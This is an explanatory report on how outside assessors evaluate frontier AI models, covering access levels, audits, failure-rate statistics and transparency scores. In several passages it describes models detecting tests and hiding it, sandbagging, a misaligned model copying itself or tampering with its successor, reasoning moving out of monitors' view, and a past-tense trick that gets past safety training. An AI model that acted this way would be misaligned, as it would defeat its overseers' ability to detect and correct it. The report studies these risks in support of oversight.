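# Whether AI systems become harder to assess as they gain influence, and how outside evaluators get their evidence

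## Who assesses AI systems and what they are allowed to see

AI developers test their own models before releasing them. In an outside assessment, people the developer does not employ judge those models or the developer's safety practices. They may carry out an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, or an audit, which checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and may include evaluations. The value of either depends heavily on what the developer lets the assessors see, which has usually been little. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most assessors had the same access as any customer.

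Suppose a developer announces that "this model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid". The example is invented, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, uses a very similar sentence about biological weapons to illustrate a safety claim.

### The assessors

METR and Apollo Research are the most often mentioned non-profit evaluators. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) mentions work with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These can draw on people with classified knowledge, which matters for questions such as where a real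 power grid is weak. Commercial firms such as Gray Swan try to break models' safeguards. Academics mostly work with released products.

Journalists seldom test models, but they do check whether companies do what they promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers with a pilot programme that looked much more restrictive. Access of the kind Altman promised is now usually called embedded assessment.

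People disagree about which of these assessors to trust. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Huo (2026) described doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators' dependence on developers is probably the more awkward problem. As Brundage and colleagues point out, evaluators need a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and a company can decline to invite back an evaluator whose last report embarrassed it.

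Developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can, as Apollo Research concedes. Brundage and colleagues still see a need for outside evaluators, because a company's staff can share blind spots about how strangers will use a product, and because the company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell also wants to sell it. They cite pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early. The British and American institutes have also found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, though this track record is short.

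For the grid claim, an outsider might rerun the developer's own tests, design different ones, or provide a control-systems engineer if the developer has none. The Frontier Model Forum calls these confirmation, robustness and supplementation respectively, though supplementation is closer to consulting than to checking the claim.

### One model, from training to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published a fair amount about its early history, which makes it a convenient case to follow.

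During training, developers save versions of a model called checkpoints. An outsider could in principle test these as they appear, or search the training data for material such as manuals for electrical substation equipment. UK AISI suggests testing whenever a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, even in mid-training. In practice, outsiders see very little at this stage. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data. To get around the secrecy, Apollo Research proposes that a third party review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion.

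Internal deployment, the developer's use of the model in its own work, comes next. Anthropic assessed the alignment of an early version of Mythos Preview (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), then opened it to staff on 24 February 2026, more than a month before the announcement. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, in which Anthropic describes the model's properties and risks, staff came to use it "quite broadly", often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had. Much of what an outsider would want to examine at this stage is outside the model itself, including logs of what it did, the monitoring, and the rules on who may use it for what. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside tests often came at the final checkpoint, shortly before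 release. By then a misaligned model could already have started an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tampered with its successor.

Shortly before release, outside testers typically get a nearly finished version of an AI system through an API, a connection over which their software sends inputs and collects outputs. The testers need to know that customers will get the same version. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that a developer could swap versions between the test and the sale. As a simple remedy, they propose giving each version an arbitrary label that reveals nothing about its design.

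Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. So an academic who asks Fable 5 about attacking a grid learns how the safeguards respond but cannot try the version that might answer. Users' complaints, incidents and misuse at scale provide evidence that is available only after release. Models are also updated after release, and UK AISI would test again after significant updates, such as a new tool that the model can operate.

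### False reassurance and false alarm

An assessor who misses a dangerous ability gives a false reassurance, or false negative, and the developer may then release a model that does harm. Overestimating the danger is a false alarm, or false positive. It may lead the developer to withhold or severely limit a useful model, perhaps one that engineers could have used to defend the grid.

UK AISI has a test quite similar to the grid example, a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Its target is industrial control technology, which The Decoder describes as the kind used in power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed the test in April 2026, but UK AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at such attacks. DIGIT explained that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure had little to do with the industrial part. A month later, a newer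 checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Anyone who had taken the April result as support for "cannot attack a power grid" would have been falsely reassured for about a month. The April checkpoint may really have been less able, in which case the result was correct for that checkpoint but did not carry over to the next. Cooling Tower also measures what a model does by itself, which is not quite the same as what it does for an amateur. Relying on the April result in this way would have been an example of "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

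Assessors often raise false alarms because they lack context. Bucknall and colleagues recall that people were impressed when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, until they considered how many TikZ animals its training data might have contained. Similarly, a model could alarm an assessor by repeating a published account of an old attack on a power grid, even though an amateur could have found the account with a search engine.

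One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, but repeated failures don't prove that it cannot. Deeper access therefore mainly helps keep evaluators from being falsely reassured that a system lacks a capability.

### What there is to see

With black-box access, an assessor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor examine or alter the model's internal workings: its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients (which show how changing the weights would change the output). Grey-box access gives a partial view of these internals. Apollo Research argues for looking inside models on the grounds that good behaviour is more reassuring when an assessor also knows the reasons behind it.

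Researchers differ on how to classify access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it under black-box. Developers may hide this text from outsiders or show only a summary. When a model gives a useless answer about the grid, the reasoning text can help an assessor tell whether the model did not know, declined to help, or held back on purpose. However, the text is not a complete record. Apollo Research argues that a model may register that it is being tested without writing this down, and that its activations can carry signs that the text omits.

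Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Charnock and colleagues sort it into training data, deployment settings (such as the standing instructions and tools a model receives), the company's own test methods and results, and its safeguards. A developer might tell an outside evaluator only that its internal tests agree with the evaluator's, or it might hand over the transcripts.

### Three levels of access

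Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels. Each includes what the level below it allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use, including checkpoints and a version without training to refuse; reasoning text; safety filters on or off | Outline of the training data; standing instructions; safeguards and their measured performance; company statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
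| AL2 | Further training on the assessor's own data; probabilities of output words; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Detailed test methods; tool configurations and run-time settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; further training towards any objective; direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

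The twenty-day evaluation period comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week.

If an assessor with no special access asks the public product how to attack a substation and it refuses, the refusal is evidence about the safeguards but almost no evidence about the model's ability. At AL1, the assessor can switch off the filters, use a version that does not refuse, and compare how far novices get in a simulated control network with and without its help. If they make no progress even with help, the claim gains some support. But Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators at this level to find only obvious problems, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and the results depend on the assessor's skill at getting the model to show its full ability. The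 security risk is moderate, since the model's design stays hidden but a dishonest evaluator could misuse the unguarded model.

AL2 helps assessors detect abilities that surface rarely. If a model gives the right command at a decisive step 3% of the time, an assessor who samples twenty answers will miss it more often than not (0.97 to the power of 20 is about 0.54), while an attacker who asks two hundred times will almost certainly get it. An assessor who can read the model's word probabilities has a much better chance of spotting the 3% without so much sampling. Further training on control-system manuals would show how close the model is to being useful, and the filters' responses would show which rewordings nearly get past them. More precise estimates also guard against false alarms from a lucky run. However, AL2 increases the developer's risk, since outsiders can use word probabilities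 to work out a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of ways round the filters would help real attackers.

At AL3, the assessor can look in the activations for signs that the model is underperforming deliberately, and can alter its internal states to bring out abilities that questioning misses. The assessor could also use the transcripts to check whether the company's own testers gave the model a fair try at the grid task, and the dataset breakdown to help judge whether an alarming answer was only recall. AL3 gives the strongest protection against both errors, but it is also the most dangerous level to grant, because activations and gradients could let someone reconstruct parts of the model, conceivably even its weights. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or requiring assessors to work on site. Charnock and colleagues judged that companies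 could clearly provide AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Assessors also have secrets to protect. A developer that runs the API can record the test questions, and if they end up in training data, the next model's score on them means little. Questions about a power grid's real weaknesses would be dangerous in anyone's logs. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements seldom protect assessors' secrets.

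Even AL3 access does not let an assessor prove that a system cannot do something. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. An assessor with full access for three days may well learn less than one with AL1 access for two months.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Even if good tests correctly show that a model can't help an amateur attack the power grid, the company's technology could still be the source of such an attack. The company may run a stronger model internally with fewer restrictions. It may later give the tested model a new tool, or build it into an agent that combines individually harmless steps. It may also protect its public product well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of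 assessing one part correctly but the whole incorrectly.

This is why they want audits to cover the whole company. An auditor would test models, but would also read incident reports and records of release decisions, check how the company uses its computing hardware, and interview staff about whether people follow the written procedures. Brundage and colleagues sort such audits into four levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust. After a first-level audit, costing very roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably assists with novel cyberattacks. In a second-level audit, costing perhaps $1 million or more, the auditor would reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules for that model. Neither level could rule out that the company was deliberately deceiving the auditor.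 The two highest levels are meant to rule this out, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

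## Why outsiders might learn less, or more, as AI systems gain influence

The historian of science David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people usually discover a technology's effects on society only after it has become hard to change. He gave the example of the car, whose design and use people could still have changed quite easily in 1908, when they could not foresee air pollution or the problems caused by lead in petrol. Once the damage was obvious, change was slow and expensive. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that other technologies develop around a successful one, so changing it means changing many things at once.

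Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to advise people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought people could not know early on. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars in general. Testing an AI model before release is an attempt to gain some foresight about its effects.

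The dilemma is partly good news for outside assessors, because knowledge grows with use and only the power to act on it declines. If AI followed this pattern, outsiders would know far more about a model with a hundred million users than about one with a hundred, and their main difficulty would be getting anyone to change it.

AI may fit the pattern badly. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a new technology is fairly easy to manage if it does harm in a familiar way, since even a radically new factory emits substances that chemists already understand. The article places AI among the diffuse, weakly defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on what people do with them. Evaluators with years of experience of a model that drafts emails may therefore have learned little about how the same model would run a company's servers.

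AI systems also change while people are still learning about them. Most current language models stay fixed between updates, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model which kept learning after release could drift away from the behaviour that testers approved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a more general problem, in which important changes to a system come faster than anyone can assess and respond to them. Such a lag does not prove that assessors are falling further behind, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone a release.

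AI systems may be easy to change for only a short time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that continuous deployment in critical infrastructure makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant harm.

### Evidence available and evidence needed

Outsiders get evidence about AI systems by running tests, reading documents, questioning staff and studying incidents, and they need enough of it to support the decision they face. Both the evidence available and the evidence needed can grow. If the need grows faster, assessment gets harder even though outsiders know more than they used to. Disputes about whether AI is becoming harder to assess often confuse the two.

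Suppose an outside team checks 500 short programs written by a model this year, and next year checks 1,000 programs that each take a person a week to read. The team will have twice as many results but probably less idea of whether the work is sound. A company citing the doubled sample and a critic citing the parts nobody understood would both be telling the truth.

"Consequential" is also ambiguous, because a system may be consequential for being very capable or for having very many users. Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use in April 2026, was consequential mainly because of its capability. Wide use would make even a mediocre homework chatbot consequential if it had a hundred million users.

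An AI system can gain influence by becoming more capable or more widely used, and the two call for different evidence. With a very capable model, an assessor worries about the worst thing it could do, even once, and about whether it is hiding an ability. A very widely used model can hurt thousands of people through failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Wide use also produces a good deal of evidence through complaints, logs and accidents, whereas greater capability produces none by itself and may make existing records harder to interpret.

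A system's safety is separate from outsiders' ability to assess it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raised the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, outsiders would find it harder to confirm the improvement in safety.

### Why the evidence might shrink

Harder tasks take longer to check. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives an example from law. If a model sorts legal requests by area of law, a tester can compare its answers with the right ones. If it prepares a court filing, there is no single right answer, and competent lawyers will disagree about strategy. The work that would change the profession most is also the hardest to test. Tests with clear answers also stop distinguishing between models once every model scores near the top.

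Testers may also miss some of what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe tests of whether GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. It initially exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime ran the same model with different supporting software, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. That seems achievable if the attackers are amateurs, but much less so if the attacker is a hostile state.

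Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have detected it. If so, greater capability would make this part of the evidence worse.

Secrecy may also limit what outsiders learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies usually limit what they share about training data, partly to protect intellectual property and security. Outsiders cannot build a comparable model to study instead, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A company has more to lose from a leak if its model has commercial, military or criminal value, and its caution may be quite reasonable when the value is military or criminal.

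A model may do important things before the public hears of it, as Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Internal use produces records, but they belong to the company.

#### The UK AI Security Institute's report on oversight

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) is the most systematic statement of the pessimistic case. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and academia, and combined the interviews with a literature review and their own analysis. They define oversight as the ability to detect unwanted behaviour or properties, whether by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use or investigating an incident afterwards.

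UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, describes existing oversight techniques as largely working well on today's systems. They work because today's models mostly reason in text that people can read, have a limited ability to game tests, and represent ideas internally in ways that people can partly interpret. Future models may not have these properties, and the report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. For instance, a developer might adopt an architecture in which the model reasons entirely in its internal states. This would remove the written chain of thought, which the report describes as the most informative signal for monitoring. A model might also store its memories as strings of numbers instead of notes in English.

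Assessors would still have other methods, but none could yet make up for the loss. They could monitor a model's actions alone, which works when the harm is obvious but much less well when it looks like ordinary work. They could examine the model's internals, but the more advanced techniques are not mature enough for wide use where safety depends on them. Training models to be honest about their own behaviour is at an early stage.

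These are expert forecasts. "Likely" in the report means a 55–75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The main conclusion applies only if nobody intervenes effectively. The experts disagreed about some of the most important points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace readable text and whether staged opportunities to misbehave reveal anything about how a model really behaves. Taylor, giving a personal view, called current oversight "pretty decent" and thought people could usually catch an AI that was deliberately doing something bad.

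The report is mostly about oversight in general, including oversight by developers, who have far more access than anyone else. If developers lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, outsiders lose it too. A developer could also keep the reasoning readable but refuse to show it to outsiders. UK AISI also warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on.

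### Why the evidence might grow

The most direct reason outsiders might learn more is one Collingridge himself observed, that use reveals a technology's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, which seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was in effect relying on doctors having already spotted the condition. Internal validation had not exposed this flaw, but use in hospitals did. Similarly, the developers of an early Bing chatbot known as "Sydney" evidently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and learned otherwise once the public used it.

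Accidents can also create the institutions that study later ones. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts that no emergency teams existed when the first major internet worm spread, and that the shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team.

However, outsiders can't always get the evidence that exists. A hospital can count its own sepsis cases and compare them with the alerts. Someone studying chatbots usually needs the company's logs, and Bengio and colleagues list limited access to real conversations among the obstacles to independent research on how chatbots and AI companions affect people. Wide use therefore helps outsiders most where they can see its effects without the developer's cooperation.

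Rising stakes should also attract money, staff and legislation. Aviation and nuclear power are encouraging precedents. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experts could not reliably calculate the chance of a catastrophe in either industry, but that societies managed the risk well because almost everyone accepted the need for strict controls. Engineers built in several layers of protection, and aviation authorities closely tracked minor failures before they became fatal. But these industries had advantages that AI lacks. A nuclear regulator, for example, deals with a small number of identifiable plants, while one AI model may be part of thousands of products, many of which its developer has never seen.

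There are some signs of a similar response to AI. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also report that China, the European Union and the United States have called for and begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies.

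Audits may be harder to staff than to fund. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Chiodo also thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. If he is even partly right, the number of pages a company discloses is a poor measure of what outsiders can learn.

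AI might solve part of the staffing problem. Taylor notes that developers increasingly use AI systems to read other AI systems' reasoning, and an automated reader can get through far more text than a person. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that harder tasks take longer to check. But it only helps outsiders who have the logs, and the automated reader may share the blind spots of the model it is reading. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods tend to fail together.

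#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reassurance, arguing that even after AI methods are invented and developed into products, adopting those products takes decades. They and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as those on insurance and criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because safety limited how far each round of testing could expand on the last. Factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because they first had to reorganise around it.

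If AI follows this course, outsiders will have time to gather the evidence they need. Small trials will expose many failures before hospitals or courts depend on a system, and regulators can insist on seeing the results before allowing wider use.

Adoption figures can support either side. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading systems each week, and judged that AI was being adopted faster than the personal computer had been. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the number of users doesn't measure how much they rely on AI, which is fair, though their own figures are more than two years old.

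A more serious objection is that AI progress may not depend on adoption by the rest of the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the suggestion that a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills that let it improve quickly in other areas without much feedback from real use. Software companies, especially AI developers, also adopt AI much faster than hospitals do. The slow-adoption argument is therefore fairly strong for medicine and law, but weak inside the companies that build the models.

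### From clean tests to a billion uses

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Tests often make systems look more useful than they are, and they can also miss harm. In one study they cite, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

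Even without such a gap, scale makes assessment harder. Suppose a system fails at a fixed but unknown rate p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

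After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed per day at 1 million uses | Failures allowed per day at 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
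| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 0.001 | 1 |

Wider use raises the need for evidence if the goal is to limit the total number of failures, but not if it is only to keep each user's risk low. Someone with the second goal can rely on the same 10,000 trials at any scale, while someone with the first needs ten times as many trials whenever use grows tenfold. Looking only at each user's risk is sensible for a chatbot that occasionally ruins a recipe, but the total matters if it occasionally helps someone make a weapon. Greater capability makes more failures that serious, so capability and wider use compound each other's effect on the need for evidence.

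The last row of the table also gives some support to the optimists. No testing team is likely to run three billion careful trials, but a system used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days, though somebody has to recognise the failures among them.

All of these figures rest on assumptions that real tests often break:

- The trials must be independent. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 questions, and the model gets all the versions of a question either right or wrong, the tester really has 100 trials and an upper bound of 3%.
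- The tester must recognise every failure. A checker that misses half of them doubles the bound, to 0.06%.
- The system must stay the same. A developer who fixes each failure and counts only the clean run that follows, or who updates the model after the tests, has bounded the failure rate of something else.
- Test inputs must resemble real use.

The last assumption matters most. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a score on a set of questions supports predictions about similar questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from such a set. If a model were used a billion times a day, and one use in a thousand were of a kind that no tester thought of and that the model always failed at, it could pass every test and still fail a million times a day. Bengio and colleagues mention a real weakness of this sort, in which putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a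 model's safety training. Attackers look for such weaknesses, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to misuse. The assumption also fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even if the inputs look realistic to a person. Methods for forecasting rare failures can get more information from a limited number of tests, but they need assumptions of their own.

### What each argument predicts

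Each of these arguments implies something outsiders should be able to see by now, so the events of 2023 to 2026 offer a way to test them.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks are slower to check | Tests of the strongest models cost more and give vaguer results | Assessors build good new tests as fast as the old ones wear out |
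| Models notice tests | Newer models recognise tests more often, and show it less | Assessors create tests that models cannot tell from real use |
| Secrecy rises with value | Companies disclose less as their models earn more | Leading companies disclose more without legal pressure |
| Important use comes before release | Outsiders arrive after staff have already relied on a model | Outsiders examine models during training and early internal use |
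| Wide use produces evidence | Incidents reach outsiders and change later tests | Companies keep the records, or testers carry on as before |
| Stakes attract resources | Assessors gain staff, time and legal rights to information | Access still depends mainly on a company's goodwill |
| AI helps with assessment | Small teams check much more work and find problems that people missed | Automated checkers miss the same problems as people |
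| Slow adoption leaves time to learn | Serious failures appear first in small or low-stakes uses | The first warning comes from a high-stakes use or from inside a developer |

Most of the pessimistic predictions and most of the optimistic ones can come true together. For example, companies might publish more pages while outsiders check a smaller share of the important work their models do. Counting disclosures or tests would then suggest progress, so the comparison also has to include what people were trying to decide and how much evidence they needed.

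If a system's capability is the main obstacle to assessing it, outsiders should struggle most with powerful models that hardly anyone uses, including those a company hasn't released. If the main obstacle is how widely a system is used, the worst surprises should come from popular products whose abilities were never especially alarming.

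## What developers publish: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most direct attempt to measure whether AI companies disclose less about their models as those models become more valuable. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched it in 2023 and produce it with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and elsewhere. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people can adapt to many uses.

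In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 41 out of 100. Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, although Stanford HAI titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### How companies earn points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use and effects. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct, so one that reports using a huge amount of water in training scores the same as one that reports using very little.

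Two researchers score every indicator separately and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Companies can then contest the result or supply more information, which raised the average 2025 score by nearly 10 points.

The researchers choose companies for their prominence. In 2025 they contacted 23, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers wrote reports for six more that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI (the maker of Grok) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, one of which said its staff were too busy. Each score covers one flagship model. For the companies that submitted reports, this was their flagship as of May 2025. OpenAI's was o3, which it has long since superseded.

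| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) | Seven companies' own reports, six by the researchers |

As of early December 2026, there is no newer edition.

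The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, and all eight companies that appeared in both improved, by 19 points on average. Much of the gain came from the new reports, in which each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators (Stanford CRFM, 2024). The reports are public, so outsiders did learn more. But the companies disclosed this information because a university team asked for it, so the rise is weak evidence about what they publish unprompted.

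### Did companies become less open?

The average score fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and about two thirds of that drop came from a change in which companies were scored. Five developers that had averaged about 63 points in 2024 were missing in 2025, while four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points on average.

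| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |
| The nine without IBM and Writer | 54 | 39 | −15 |

The third row leaves out Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. That change matters because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report, whereas the researchers can only report what they find. Without these two companies, the decline almost disappears.

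However, the declines in the second and third rows are small only because two companies raised the average. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells models to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The other seven companies' scores fell. Mistral went from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while the remaining four lost fewer than 10 points each.

The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from older ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now needed to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and could often earn a point by stating that they lacked some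 information and naming who held it. A company that published the same things in both years would probably have scored a little lower in 2025, so the losses of under 10 points are weak evidence that a company became less transparent.

The best evidence of growing secrecy is that companies no longer disclose some information they used to publish. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but gave no figure the next time. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Because Wan and colleagues picked these cases as examples, they show that some companies withdrew information, but not that the industry withdrew more than it added.

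The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This isn't clear evidence of declining cooperation either, because the two lists of companies differed, and Anthropic discussed its score with the researchers at length even though it didn't write a report.

The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so the 2025 average was still above the 2023 one. The 2023 average may be too low because the researchers searched public documents by hand. When they tried an AI search agent in 2025, it found relevant material that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The agent also missed things that people found, and experts had to remove its irrelevant results. Several large developers probably became less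 open between 2024 and 2025, but the index can't show that AI companies in general publish less than they did in 2023.

### What companies keep to themselves

The subjects companies are least open about have changed little. Stanford CRFM (2023) found that companies earned 20% of the available points for data and 17% for computing power in the index's first edition. The table gives the 2025 scores for some of the main subjects, as percentages of the available points.

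| Subject | Average of 13 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing power | 26% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| Usage data | 25% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Impact | 29% | 14% | 29% | 29% | 0% | 86% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
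| Rules for users | 69% | 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data, but they expect future transparency scores to rise because of a new European legal requirement to publish summaries of it. The worst omission for outside assessors is probably that no company adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model, so they can't tell which test scores to discount.

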